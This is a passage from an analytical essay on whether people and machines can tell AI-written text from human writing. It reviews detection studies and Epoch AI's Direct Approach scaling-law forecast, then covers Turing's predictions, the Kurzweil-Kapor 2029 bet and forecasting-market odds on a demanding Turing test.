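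In practice, a judge often has only one conversation to go on. With a single conversation, GPTZero's accuracy was 77%, which is high enough to be useful for screening accounts but too low to justify accusing anyone.

### A very large study of mostly old models

The largest collection of reading tests is *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October. It contains 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges across three language tasks and three vision tasks. Detectability was close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, at 0.57 for conversations and image captions and 0.53 for word associations.

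The headline figures mainly reflect the technology of 2022, which is older than the publication date suggests. The machine word associations came from Word2vec, a method from 2013, and versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Most of the machine conversations came from GPT-3 and Blenderbot 3, a chatbot Meta released in 2022. Zhang and colleagues later added some newer systems, including GPT-4o, which scored between 0.44 and 0.56 on all six tasks.

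The test conditions and the readers' poor judgement help explain why models this weak came so close to passing. The conversations were friendly chats about subjects like music and films, and neither speaker was trying to expose the other. When two copies of GPT-3 got stuck repeating themselves, the researchers generated the conversation again, which removed some of the most obvious failures. The readers also had trouble telling people from machines. When Blenderbot talked to another copy of itself, they took it for a human 67% of the time, slightly more often than they recognised two real people talking to each other as human.

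#### Why the classifiers did better

Blenderbot, the hardest model for people to detect, was the easiest for the researchers' classifier. In general, simple classifiers beat people on most of the tasks:

- For captions, the classifier correctly labelled 72% of human answers and 83% of machine answers, compared with 67% and 46% for people. It did this without seeing the picture.
- For word associations, it caught 91% of the machine answers, according to Harvard's summary of the study, while people caught 47%.
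- For conversations, it caught 67% of the machine's sentences and people caught 47% of the machine speakers. The classifier read one sentence at a time, and people could read the whole exchange.

The classifiers had learned from thousands of labelled examples, though, while the human judges had been given none. Zhang and colleagues also tested both with the same small number of examples, 40 for captions and 16 for conversations. People then beat the classifier on captions and matched it on conversations. They still lost on word associations and on two of the vision tasks, naming the objects in a picture and predicting where people look. Practice therefore seems to explain the classifiers' lead on captions and conversations, but not on those other tasks. This is encouraging for experts who judge conversations, because they can also get a great deal of practice, as Russell and colleagues' editors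 had.

The conversation classifier did slightly worse than people when the researchers trained it on some chatbots and tested it on another. A person who has learned to spot one chatbot may also struggle to spot a different one, but a classifier that depends on labelled examples will always be weakest just after a new model comes out.

Thirty-three of the human judges were AI experts. They recognised more of the machine answers than the other human judges did, without being significantly worse at recognising human ones. If they had just been more suspicious, they would have mislabelled more of the human answers. This is one of the few signs that knowledge of AI helps a judge, but the group was small.

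#### Better models are not always better imitators

Captioning models with higher quality scores were not always harder to tell from people. Researchers usually score a caption by how closely its wording matches captions that people have written for the same picture. GIT scored higher than BLIP, but BLIP was better at passing as human. Other pairs of models were about equally easy to detect even though their quality scores differed.

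Zhang and colleagues explain this with a picture of a mostly hidden dog. If people mistake it for a wolf, a machine that makes the same mistake imitates them better than one that correctly says "dog". So rapid progress on benchmarks does not by itself imply rapid progress at passing as human. The evidence comes from a single task and a handful of models, but it agrees with *IMPersona*, where a small model trained on a person's messages imitated that person better than far more capable models did.

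### Does it help to ask the questions?

The same researchers also ran a live test, with very different results. Judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 through a phone app and identified the machine every time, even though some games allowed only one question. They were also right every time when the human witnesses tried to pass as machines. Yet readers had found GPT-3.5 harder to detect than most of the other chatbots.

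Asking questions clearly helped, but the perfect score had other causes too. GPT-3.5 sometimes answered a question with a refusal that identified it as an AI program. Its answers also differed in length and timing from those of people typing on phones. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3 and disabled its safeguards, the judges began to make mistakes.

Another difference is that the readers saw friendly chat, while the live judges saw answers to questions meant to expose a machine. A fairer comparison gives readers the transcripts of real interrogations. Researchers call this a displaced test when people read the transcripts and an inverted test when a machine does.

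Cameron Jones has worked on two experiments of this kind, with conflicting results. In the first, people who read the transcripts were less accurate than the original interrogators and scored below chance overall. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did no better as judges, and all three kinds of judge identified the best GPT-4 witness as human more often than they did real people. In the replication, human readers did about as well as live interrogators, while language models did significantly worse than people.

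If the replication is right, judging well depends on someone having asked revealing questions, not necessarily the judge. The difference between friendly chat and interrogation would then explain much of the contrast in Zhang and colleagues' results. But this probably applies only to ordinary interrogators, who mostly make small talk and rarely pursue a suspicious answer, so a reader loses little by being unable to ask questions. An expert who notices something odd can spend the next five minutes asking about it, which someone reading the transcript cannot do.

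The language models' poor scores in both experiments fit the later evidence. On the *Inverse Turing Bench* transcripts, GPT-4 did no better than guessing, and only later models clearly beat people as judges.

### Three machines found in 98 tests

In late October, the Digital Trends article *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reported that seven chatbots had identified just three AI participants in 98 tests. This seems to contradict GPT-5's success as a judge.

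The story very probably describes *When machines judge humanness*, a preprint with a matching design. Seven language models each asked a hidden participant up to ten questions, and the participant was either a person or another model. The seven models included ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, and most came out in the first months of 2025. The story therefore covered models that were roughly a year and a half old.

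Their age alone could explain much of the difference. Claude Opus 4.1, which is newer than all seven, scored only about 60% on the *Inverse Turing Bench* transcripts.

The tasks differed as well. GPT-5 compared two answers and knew that one was the AI's. The seven chatbots judged one participant at a time, so a chatbot biased towards answering "human" could call everyone human and find no machines. Language models often have this bias. In the speech test reported in *Human or Machine?*, nine AI judges averaged 45% accuracy, against 73% for people, and several labelled nearly every conversation as human. Finding three machines is a low result, but without the verdicts on the human participants, it doesn't show how well the chatbots could tell people from machines.

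Finally, some of the hidden models had detailed instructions for the test, while GPT-5 was judging undisguised answers. GPT-5.5, a better judge than any of the seven, scored 93%, but only 58% when the machine had a persona. The two results are compatible because recent language models are good at recognising ordinary AI prose but much worse at recognising a model in character, and models from early 2025 were poor at both.

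### Should a machine count as an expert judge?

The case for counting machines as judges is that GPT-5, like any other expert judge, has relevant skill and only the text to go on when it reads two short answers. If a machine can still tell which answer came from an AI, the claim that nobody can tell is false.

Statistical detectors are a harder case because Copeland would not let an interrogator bring equipment, and a program that calculates the probability of every word seems much like equipment. Its expertise is also narrower than a person's. GPTZero identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 caught it in every game. Hager and colleagues describe GPTZero as more of a detector of language models than of AI. Any person would find ELIZA's answers absurd, but GPTZero often misses ELIZA because its text doesn't resemble the output of the models GPTZero was built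 to detect.

Requiring a machine to fool every detector would also change the question. A model could converse so well that no person, however skilled, ever caught it, yet a classifier could still identify it because it used slightly too many commas. By any ordinary standard, that model would have closed the gap in conversation.

Detectors are best used as measuring instruments. They show how much trace of machine authorship remains in the text, and so how much room a human expert has to improve. A language model that reads and questions as a person does can reasonably count as a judge, provided its results are kept separate from people's. Merging them would hide the main finding, that people's scores have fallen while the best machine judges have improved.

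The distinction between human and machine judges matters less for fraud, since a suspicious person can consult any tool they like. On the *Inverse Turing Bench* transcripts, GPTZero often missed ELIZA and the language models often missed the personas, so a person who used both would have missed few machines. They would still need a conversation long enough to analyse and a reason to check it.

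## Predicting indistinguishability from scaling laws

The amount of text a judge, human or machine, needs to tell AI writing from human writing is one measure of the gap between them. Researchers can in principle predict this amount, unlike a win rate, from a model's size and training data before they build the model. The prediction starts from an imaginary judge who makes perfect use of the evidence.

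### The ideal judge

Suppose a judge knows exactly how likely a human and the machine each are to send any message. The witness writes "haha no idea", which a human would send at that point 2% of the time and the machine 1% of the time, so the judge doubles the odds that the witness is human. The judge multiplies the odds again after each further message. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that no detector can do better than one that compares these two likelihoods.

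Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A message that doubles the odds provides ln 2, or about 0.69, units of evidence, called nats. The average evidence per message from a human witness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability that a human sends message x, Q(x) is the probability that the machine does, and the sum covers every possible message. The divergence is zero only if the two probabilities match for every message.

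Suppose the divergence is 0.05 nats per message and the judge accepts a 5% chance of error either way. In a sequential test, the judge keeps reading until the odds reach 19 to 1 in one direction, which takes ln 19, or 2.94 nats of evidence. Since 5% of tests reach the wrong verdict, the net evidence averages 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94, or 2.65 nats. Dividing by 0.05 gives about 53 messages. If a better model halves the divergence, the judge needs about 106.

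Progress can therefore be measured by how long a conversation a machine can hold before a judge can tell it from a human. This measure still works once ordinary judges do no better than chance. Any claim that a machine is "indistinguishable" must also specify a length, because an ideal judge can detect any difference, however small, with enough text.

For a conversation of fixed length, the divergence also gives an approximate d′ of √(2 × messages × KL). Ten messages at 0.05 nats each give a d′ of 1, or 76% accuracy in a three-party test.

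### The Direct Approach

Nobody can calculate the divergence directly, because that would require knowing the true probability of every human message. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed inferring the divergence from how well a model predicts human text. Epoch AI, the research institute where they worked, calls this the Direct Approach.

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. A model's loss is its average error at this task, in nats per token. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to their losses, now called the Chinchilla scaling law after a model they built to test it:

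L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains.

E is supposed to represent the unpredictability, or entropy, of human writing, since even a perfect predictor can't know which of several sensible words somebody will choose. The other two terms are the error that more training can remove. A predictor's loss equals the entropy of the text plus the divergence between the text and the model, so if E is the entropy, the removable error is the divergence. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens for each, which gives a removable error of about 0.25 nats per token.

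The sequential test converts this into a length of text. Barnett and Besiroglu set the required confidence at 90%, which takes 1.76 nats of evidence on average, so an ideal judge would recognise Chinchilla's text after about 7 tokens, or five words. No person could do that, and real programs also need more text. The detectors in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023) kept improving noticeably up to about 75 to 100 tokens.

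Barnett and Besiroglu therefore multiply the length by a "slowdown factor" for human judges. They suggest the factor could reflect a person giving every piece of evidence too little weight, or noticing only a fraction of it. A poll of Epoch staff produced a median factor of about 53, with a 15% chance that the factor is below 10 and a 15% chance that it is above 290. A factor of 53 increases Chinchilla's length from 7 tokens to about 380.

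The final choice is how long the machine must remain indistinguishable from a human. Barnett and Besiroglu based this on the length of a scientific paper because they wanted to predict the automation of science. Epoch AI gives an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. With middle values for both the length and the slowdown, the formula gives a training requirement of about 10³⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations), ten billion times that of the largest training run at the time.

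Epoch AI regards such figures as a soft upper bound, since a machine could automate research without imitating researchers. It therefore scaled the whole distribution toward 10²⁵ FLOP by a factor of 5/7. If the factor applies to the distance between exponents, 10³⁵ becomes about 10³². Epoch AI then added projections for spending, hardware and algorithms. The resulting model gave a 57% chance that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution would arrive by 2030, with a median date of 2029.

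### What the formula implies for a conversation

We can apply the same formula to a Turing test, although that date is not a forecast for one. A witness might write 1,500 words, or about 2,000 tokens, in an hour of questioning. The table shows how the result depends on the judge.

| Slowdown factor | Chinchilla's text gives it away after | Training needed to last 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 tokens | 10³³ FLOP |
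| 53 | 380 tokens | 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 250 | 1,800 tokens | 10²⁴ FLOP |

The largest training run in early 2023 used about 10²⁵ FLOP. So either developers already had enough compute to train a model that could fool an expert for an hour, or they needed a hundred million times more than anyone had used. All three factors are well within the range that Epoch's staff considered plausible.

The formula gives a more definite estimate of the pace. Ten times as much training compute makes the surviving length only about 42% longer, and doubling the length takes about 90 times the compute. This relationship, which Barnett and Besiroglu call linear, is a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic, as on their chart. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, a year of algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given quality to about a third, but the compute needed for further improvement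 still rises just as steeply.

If spending, hardware and algorithms together increased effective compute tenfold every year, the surviving length would double about every two years. That progress would be steady but slow compared with the effect of a persona prompt, which costs almost nothing.

### How firm are the numbers?

*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, makes a general objection to such forecasts. It is easy to extend a trend in perplexity (another way of expressing loss), but nobody knows which level of perplexity corresponds to which ability. The Direct Approach does convert loss to the length of text that fools a judge, but the conversion depends on the slowdown factor, which Epoch AI calls perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

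Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (May 2024) tested how much these choices matter, starting from a version of the model with a median date of 2033. Assuming judges are only two to five times slower than the ideal moved the median to 2076. Requiring the machine to last ten times as long moved it to 2057.

The scaling law is also in doubt. In April 2024, Epoch's researchers reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published chart and found that DeepMind's formula didn't fit it. Their fit puts E at 1.82 instead of 1.69, which lowers Chinchilla's removable error from about 0.25 to 0.14 nats. When Convergence Analysis put the new constants into Epoch's Python notebook, which uses a slightly different version of the model, the median requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044.

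A bigger problem is that E may not equal the entropy of human text. E is the loss that one family of models would approach with unlimited size and data, and those models may have limitations, such as how much earlier text they can use. Barnett accepts this but argues that E should equal the entropy for a sufficiently flexible family of models.

Even a small gap between E and the true entropy would matter, though. The middle estimate for scientific papers requires a divergence of about 0.004 nats per token, while the standard error of E in Epoch's own fit is 0.03. If E is 0.03 nats above the true entropy, a judge with a slowdown of 53 would catch even an infinitely large model after about 3,100 tokens, or less than two hours of conversation. More training of the same kind would not lengthen that time.

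### Is the slowdown constant?

Barnett and Besiroglu predicted that an experienced judge's slowdown relative to an ideal judge would be the same for every model, and proposed an experiment to check. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it, with rewards for speed and for accurate confidence. The researchers would then compare the volunteers' speed with the ideal judge's. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

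The short-story answers that Zhao and colleagues collected allow a rough check. If people notice a fixed fraction of the evidence, the slowdown equals the square of the ratio of the ideal judge's d′ to theirs. With the researchers' classifier standing in for the ideal judge, the slowdown was about 10 for GPT-4's answers and 28 for GPT-5's. Neither figure is reliable, because the judges were ordinary people and the classifier was imperfect. But an increase would make sense if the most noticeable clues disappear first, and it would mean machines fool people sooner than a constant factor implies.

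Expertise makes a much larger difference. In Russell and colleagues' study, practised editors had a d′ of 3.3 and non-experts about 0.1 on the same articles. By this calculation, the editors used roughly a thousand times as much of the evidence, although the ratio is very imprecise because the non-experts' score is so close to zero. A slowdown measured on the public would therefore be useless for predicting when machines will fool experts.

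The theory doesn't fit Jones and Bergen's results. Their interrogators usually picked persona-prompted models over real people as the human in the five-minute games, but a judge who merely misses most of the evidence should be right about half the time, not less.

### Web text is not an interrogation

The scaling law describes a model's average error on text from the internet, but an interrogator can choose questions that are harder for the model than average text. Suppose small talk yields 0.02 nats of evidence per message, while questions about what the witness can see out of the window yield 1 nat. A perfect judge would need about 130 messages of small talk to reach the 5% error rates of the earlier example, but only about three messages about the view. An expert who knows what to ask could therefore beat an ideal judge who only reads ordinary text. The Direct Approach doesn't allow for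 this, because its slowdown factor can't be less than 1.

Average loss can also fall without any progress on the questions experts ask. A model might lower its loss by getting better at predicting recipes and legal notices, but still describe the view from a window as badly as before.

Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the Chinchilla law strictly applies only to the models and data used to derive it. They argue that their method would work for any task with its own scaling law. For expert conversation, finding that law would mean measuring how well models of different sizes predict human answers to experts' questions. There seems to be no such law yet.

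The scaling law covers models that have only been trained to predict text. Developers then train them further to be helpful, refuse certain requests and solve problems correctly, none of which rewards writing like a typical person. A larger model could therefore predict human text better than a smaller one before this further training, but be easier to recognise as an AI afterwards.

Further training can also make a model harder to tell from a person, as it did for the small Llama in *IMPersona*. Fine-tuning presumably reduced the differences from the person's own writing that acquaintances cared about, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a larger model.

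The general defence of this method, that it only estimates an upper bound, is reasonable for automating science. It helps much less with a Turing test, because even a brilliant machine fails if experts recognise it at once.

### Long conversations

The worked example treats messages as independent, but they aren't. A witness who mentions a sister in the third message shouldn't claim to be an only child in the fortieth. Part of this problem can be solved exactly, without assuming independence. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) shows that the divergence for a whole text is the sum of the divergences for its tokens, each calculated given everything before it.

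But the average doesn't show how the evidence is spread out. If a machine uses the same odd phrase in every message, the judge learns less from the tenth use than from the first. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) gives a formula in which the amount of text a detector needs rises with the correlation between samples. Machine text can also contain long stretches with no sign that a machine wrote them. According to *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026), a detector needs more sentences as the share of human-like passages grows.

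Contradictions have the opposite effect, because a longer conversation gives the machine more to contradict. Researchers also measure loss on text that people wrote, so the model is always continuing human writing. In a conversation, it has to build on its own earlier messages, including their mistakes. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that language behaves statistically the same way throughout a text and that a long enough sample represents the whole. They admit that this isn't true, since a word can depend on something much earlier, but consider it a useful approximation. It is probably safer for a page of text than for an hour with an expert, who may deliberately return to something the machine said at the start. Live tests with longer chats have produced conflicting results, so they don't settle the matter.

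### Predicting text better than people do

Language models overtook people at predicting text years ago, but that does not mean they could write like people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in passages from the web, showing them the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

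The comparison was somewhat unfair, because people don't think in tokens. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. In a second game, 54 people estimated how likely one token was compared with another. Their estimated perplexity was worse than that of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, but part of the reason may be that they were bad at expressing probabilities. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may have won partly by storing more general knowledge, and that a good predictor can still be poor at planning.

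GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word, but it was not a good writer. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a predictor has to consider every plausible next word, while a writer needs only one that makes sense. Prediction also rewards knowledge that few people have, such as how often a rare surname appears. Oh and Linzen (2025) report in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that as models have become better at predicting words, they have become worse at explaining how people read, because human readers don't predict nearly so well.

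A model can have a very low loss and still be easy to catch. A machine might write exactly like a person, except that one message in a hundred contains a phrase no person would use. Its divergence would be only 0.01 nats per message, so an ideal judge would need about 290 messages to be 95% sure that a human witness was human. But a judge talking to the machine would catch it at the first such phrase, after about 100 messages on average. Loss on human text measures how much a judge learns from a human witness, and the scaling law doesn't predict KL(Q‖P), which measures how much the judge learns from the machine.

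None of this refutes the Direct Approach, which compares the model with the entropy of human text rather than with people's ability to predict words. That is a far harder standard than matching people at prediction. Barnett had extrapolated perplexity to an estimated human level in a 2021 forecast, and he developed the new method partly because the old one left too much out.

### The method since 2024

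Epoch's page for the forecast lists no updates after March 2024, and there appears to be no later version with the corrected scaling law. Epoch AI also warns that the forecast's dates aren't the authors' overall view, and Barnett thought at the outset that the approach would most likely be useless for forecasting transformative AI.

More recent work from Epoch is only indirectly relevant to the method. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters should look beyond trends in past capabilities to what makes a task hard, including how much training data exists for it and what resources it takes to tell good performance from bad. Expert interrogation looks difficult on both counts, because there are few transcripts and an expert must spend time reaching each verdict.

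Epoch has also begun to measure human judges, so far with images. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (December 2026) reports that American adults correctly identify images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. To estimate a slowdown factor, Epoch would also need to know how well an ideal judge could do with the same images.

It may be better to leave out the loss. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted benchmark scores directly from the training budget, and their forecasts for larger models were more accurate than those of an earlier method. Researchers could do the same with conversation by giving a series of models from one family the same persona, counting how many messages proven experts need to catch each one,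 and fitting a curve to the results. This would require no estimate of entropy or human slowdown, and it would show within a few model sizes whether the surviving length grows as slowly as the Chinchilla law implies.

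## Forecasts and wagers on when a demanding Turing test will be passed

Most predictions about the Turing test rest on judgement rather than a formula. Their dates differ by decades, partly because they refer to different tests. Fooling an average person for five minutes is much easier than fooling a determined judge for two hours, so a forecaster could be right about one test and badly wrong about the other.

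### Turing's three dates

Turing made three forecasts within two years. In the first, in his 1950 paper, he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would make the wrong identification at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. To support this, he estimated that the machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage and that he could write about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that speed for fifty years would produce roughly a billion digits, if "nothing went into the waste-paper basket". He hoped for a faster method and suggested building a simple machine and teaching it like a child.

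In a BBC talk in May 1951, Alan Turing said that by the end of the century a machine would probably be able to answer questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man was answering. He compared the test to a viva voce, an oral examination, which suggests more searching questions than a short chat would involve.

Turing made the third forecast eight months later, in the BBC discussion with Newman, Braithwaite and Jefferson. Newman supposed it would be a long time before the machine could "stand any chance with no questions barred". Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say," which means 2052 at the earliest.

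He probably didn't improvise this. According to IEEE Spectrum, the four men read from a prepared script, which Turing had changed the most. The transcript in *The Essential Turing* comes from a copy that the BBC had not checked against the broadcast, but Diane Proudfoot, who studied the radio scripts, quotes the same figure.

Copeland takes the third forecast to mean that it would be at least 2052 before jurors mistook the machine for a person as often as they mistake a man for a woman. Newman had asked only when the machine would stand any chance, which is an easier standard and makes Turing's answer more pessimistic than Copeland's reading suggests. On either reading, the answer is hard to reconcile with the talk of May 1951. Turing may have changed his mind or pictured a much tougher test.

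Turing's 1950 forecast came true late. In 1999, the computer scientist Jim Gray wrote in *What Next?*, a list of research goals for the field, that computers were "still a long way from passing". GPT-4 fooled about half of its interrogators in five-minute chats in 2023, so Turing was off by at most 23 years. The storage he called for, a billion binary digits (125 megabytes), was available on time but was probably far too little. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which did about as well as real people in the three-party games, needs about 6.5 trillion binary digits at the usual 16 per parameter.

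If a machine passes a demanding test by 2029, it will have done so more than twenty years before Turing predicted, although machines will have taken more than twenty years longer than he predicted to pass an easy test.

### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

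Kapor argued that a computer has no body, senses or feelings, and so cannot have the experiences that people constantly talk about. He expected a smart judge to expose it by asking about them. He thought a computer couldn't make up for this by reading, because most of what people know about physical and emotional life is tacit and nobody has written it down. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a school test or winning a quiz show, because he thought these depended on retained facts, but he couldn't imagine one putting things together in new ways as people do. He also pointed to a long record of excessive optimism in AI, including the 1980s investment boom and bust around expert systems (programs meant to match human specialists).

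Kurzweil relied on exponential trends. He estimated that the brain performs about 20 million billion operations per second and expected ordinary silicon chips to match that before 2020. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, perhaps with scanners the size of blood cells travelling through its capillaries. Once a machine had basic language skills, he thought, it could learn the rest by reading all of human literature.

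Kurzweil was mostly wrong about the route. Language models draw very little on brain scans, and they learned language itself by reading. But he was right that a machine could get a very long way by reading, and Kapor's argument depended on that being false. The short tests give Kapor mixed support. Questions about human experience were among the least effective in Jones and Bergen's three-party games, while the rock climbers found ChatGPT-4 unconvincing on fear. Neither experiment gave a judge two hours with one witness, as the bet requires.

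#### The rules

The rules published in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) leave the details to a three-member committee. Each bettor fills one seat, and those two members choose a third who holds a middle position. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text message for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews per trial. A session has at least three trials. The computer and the foils may invent their life stories.

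The judges then give two kinds of verdict, and the computer has to succeed on both.

- Each judge labels every candidate human or machine. The computer must fool at least two of the three judges.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the foils.

A computer exactly as convincing as a person could easily fail. If the judges ranked at random, it would pass the ranking test 9 times in 16, or 56% of the time. It has to finish in the top two of four, which would be a 50% chance, but ties count in its favour. It would also have to pass the labelling test. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 study, interrogators judged real people to be human 67% of the time. At that rate, an equally convincing machine would fool at least two of three judges about 75% of the time.

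The rules don't specify how to combine the trials. On the ranking test alone, our perfectly human machine would have a 92% chance of passing at least one of three trials, a 59% chance of passing at least two and an 18% chance of passing all three. The committee's decision could matter more than another year of progress in AI. A machine that judges find more convincing than real people, as interrogators found GPT-4.5 in five-minute games, would have better odds, but nobody knows whether that advantage would last through two hours of questioning.

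This test is demanding mainly because of its length. The rules don't require the committee to appoint AI experts as judges, and the judges and foils must be strangers, so no one can rely on knowing the other personally. Judges also can't have help from a machine. The rules define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even through an external computer. Read literally, that definition might disqualify nearly everyone, but it presumably rules out using detectors such as GPTZero during the interviews.

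One advantage of the terms is that both men accepted them in 2002, long before anyone knew what language models would be good at, so neither could have shaped them around a particular system. Kurzweil has also shown some restraint in applying them. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), published after Eugene Goostman's supposed pass, reports that Kurzweil found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims.

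### What the forecasting sites expect

Metaculus is a website that combines probability estimates from volunteers. Matthew Barnett, who later helped develop the Direct Approach, asked its users about the bet in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). By late October 2025, 525 people had answered, and their combined forecast was an 85% chance that a machine would pass.

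Unlike the bet, Metaculus' question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) requires informed judges, who are much closer to experts. In October 2025, the median answer of 175 forecasters was 10 May 2029, and the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2026 to October 2033.

These two forecasts are further apart than they look. A median of May 2029 implies roughly a 55% chance by the end of that year, compared with 85% for the bet. Forecasters may think informed judges are much harder to fool. They may also have noticed that the bet has an organiser and a final session in 2029, while the other test will happen only if somebody runs it.

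The October figures are also more than a year old. The forecast gave a 25% chance that the informed test would be passed before 9 November 2026. That date has passed, and nobody appears to have published a successful test of this kind. Removing that 25% and changing nothing else moves the median to about 2031. But AI systems also improved a great deal during the year, which should move the median earlier again. The forecast was already moving later before October. Metaculus showed a median of 11 April 2029 in September 2025, and the October median was a month later.

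#### Lower odds on Manifold

Users of the prediction market Manifold trade with play money, and the price of a "yes" share serves as the probability. In early November 2025, a list of related markets on Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* showed a 52% chance that AI would pass the bet's test by the end of 2029. A second market on the same bet was at 55%. The main market had been at 58% in April, according to Manifold's *AGI When?*, which also records that Metaculus was at about 88% when the *AGI When?* market opened.

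| Site and date | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2025 | A machine passes the test in the bet before 2030 | 85% |
| Manifold, November 2025 | The same, by the end of 2029 | 52% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | A machine passes a long, informed, adversarial test | Median May 2029 |
| Manifold, December 2025 | A system exists that could pass a high-quality adversarial test | Expected year 2032 |
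| Manifold, May 2026 | The same | Expected year 2046 |

One possible cause of the 33-point gap on the same bet is how long traders must wait to be paid. Someone who believed the Metaculus forecast could pay 52 for a share worth 85 on average, but the money would be tied up for over four years, for a return of about 12% a year. A trader who expects to do better in short-term markets won't buy, so the price stays where it is. Metaculus has a different weakness, because nobody there loses money by leaving an old forecast in place. Only one new person answered Barnett's question between the September and October figures.

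The two groups may also give different odds even if they agree about AI. For Kurzweil to win, a capable machine must exist by 2029, somebody must enter a well-prepared version of it in a properly run session, and the judges' votes must go its way. A forecaster who puts each of these at 95%, given that the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 86%. Another who puts them at 90%, 80% and 75% arrives at 54%. These results are close to the two sites' figures, although both forecasters are confident that the machine will exist. The sites' forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but 52% needn't reflect much doubt about the technology.

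Manifold's market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* settles on the official outcome of the bet. Under its rules no other Turing test counts, even if a laboratory's system fools a room full of professors in one in 2028.

### Ability and a staged test

The last two rows of the table come from a market on ability alone, which pays out according to the year a system "capable of passing" exists. This should give the earliest date, because a machine must be able to pass before it does. In December 2025 the market's expected year was 2032, which is compatible with a median of 2029 on Metaculus because a few very late guesses raise an average more than a median. But by May 2026 the expected year had moved to 2046. Nothing obvious in AI during those five months would justify a 14-year delay, so the change probably reflects the trading more than it reflects AI.

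Questions about ability are also hard to resolve in practice, because someone must decide when the ability exists. People will disagree about that without a test, but requiring a test turns the question back into a forecast about whether anyone will hold one.

Organisers have a lot of influence over the result. Stuart Shieber's *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) describes how the committee for the first Loebner Prize spent almost two years planning. Its members realised early on that no program had any chance of passing Turing's original test, so they changed the structure and scoring to help the programs. They told the judges to respond as they would in an ordinary conversation, and selected them partly to avoid people who were too sophisticated. The committee for the Kurzweil-Kapor bet will face similar choices, but it will include a representative of each side to argue over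 them.

#### Is a purpose-built impersonator cheating?

The committee's main duty is to prevent cheating, and under the rules it must follow Turing's 1950 paper on points they leave open. This could cause a serious dispute. In *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Gonçalves (2025) defends his view that coaching disqualifies a machine. He cites a May 1951 talk in which Turing warned that a teacher could choose a machine's experiences so that it automatically grew into a form decided in advance. Turing called that "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine.

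Kapor's side could use this against any model trained to impersonate a person. If the committee took Gonçalves's view, it might exclude the model most likely to win. Kurzweil's side would have a good reply in Turing's 1950 paper. Turing considered the objection that perfect arithmetic would expose the machine, and answered that a machine "programmed for playing the game" would make deliberate mistakes, so he evidently didn't regard all preparation as cheating. In a note, Turing asks the reader to reconcile this answer with a later passage, in which human fallibility comes from learning, without special coaching.

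#### Models that admit to being machines

Another objection to early dates is that AI companies train their models to be helpful and to say that they are machines, so a model could become far more capable every year without getting any closer to passing.

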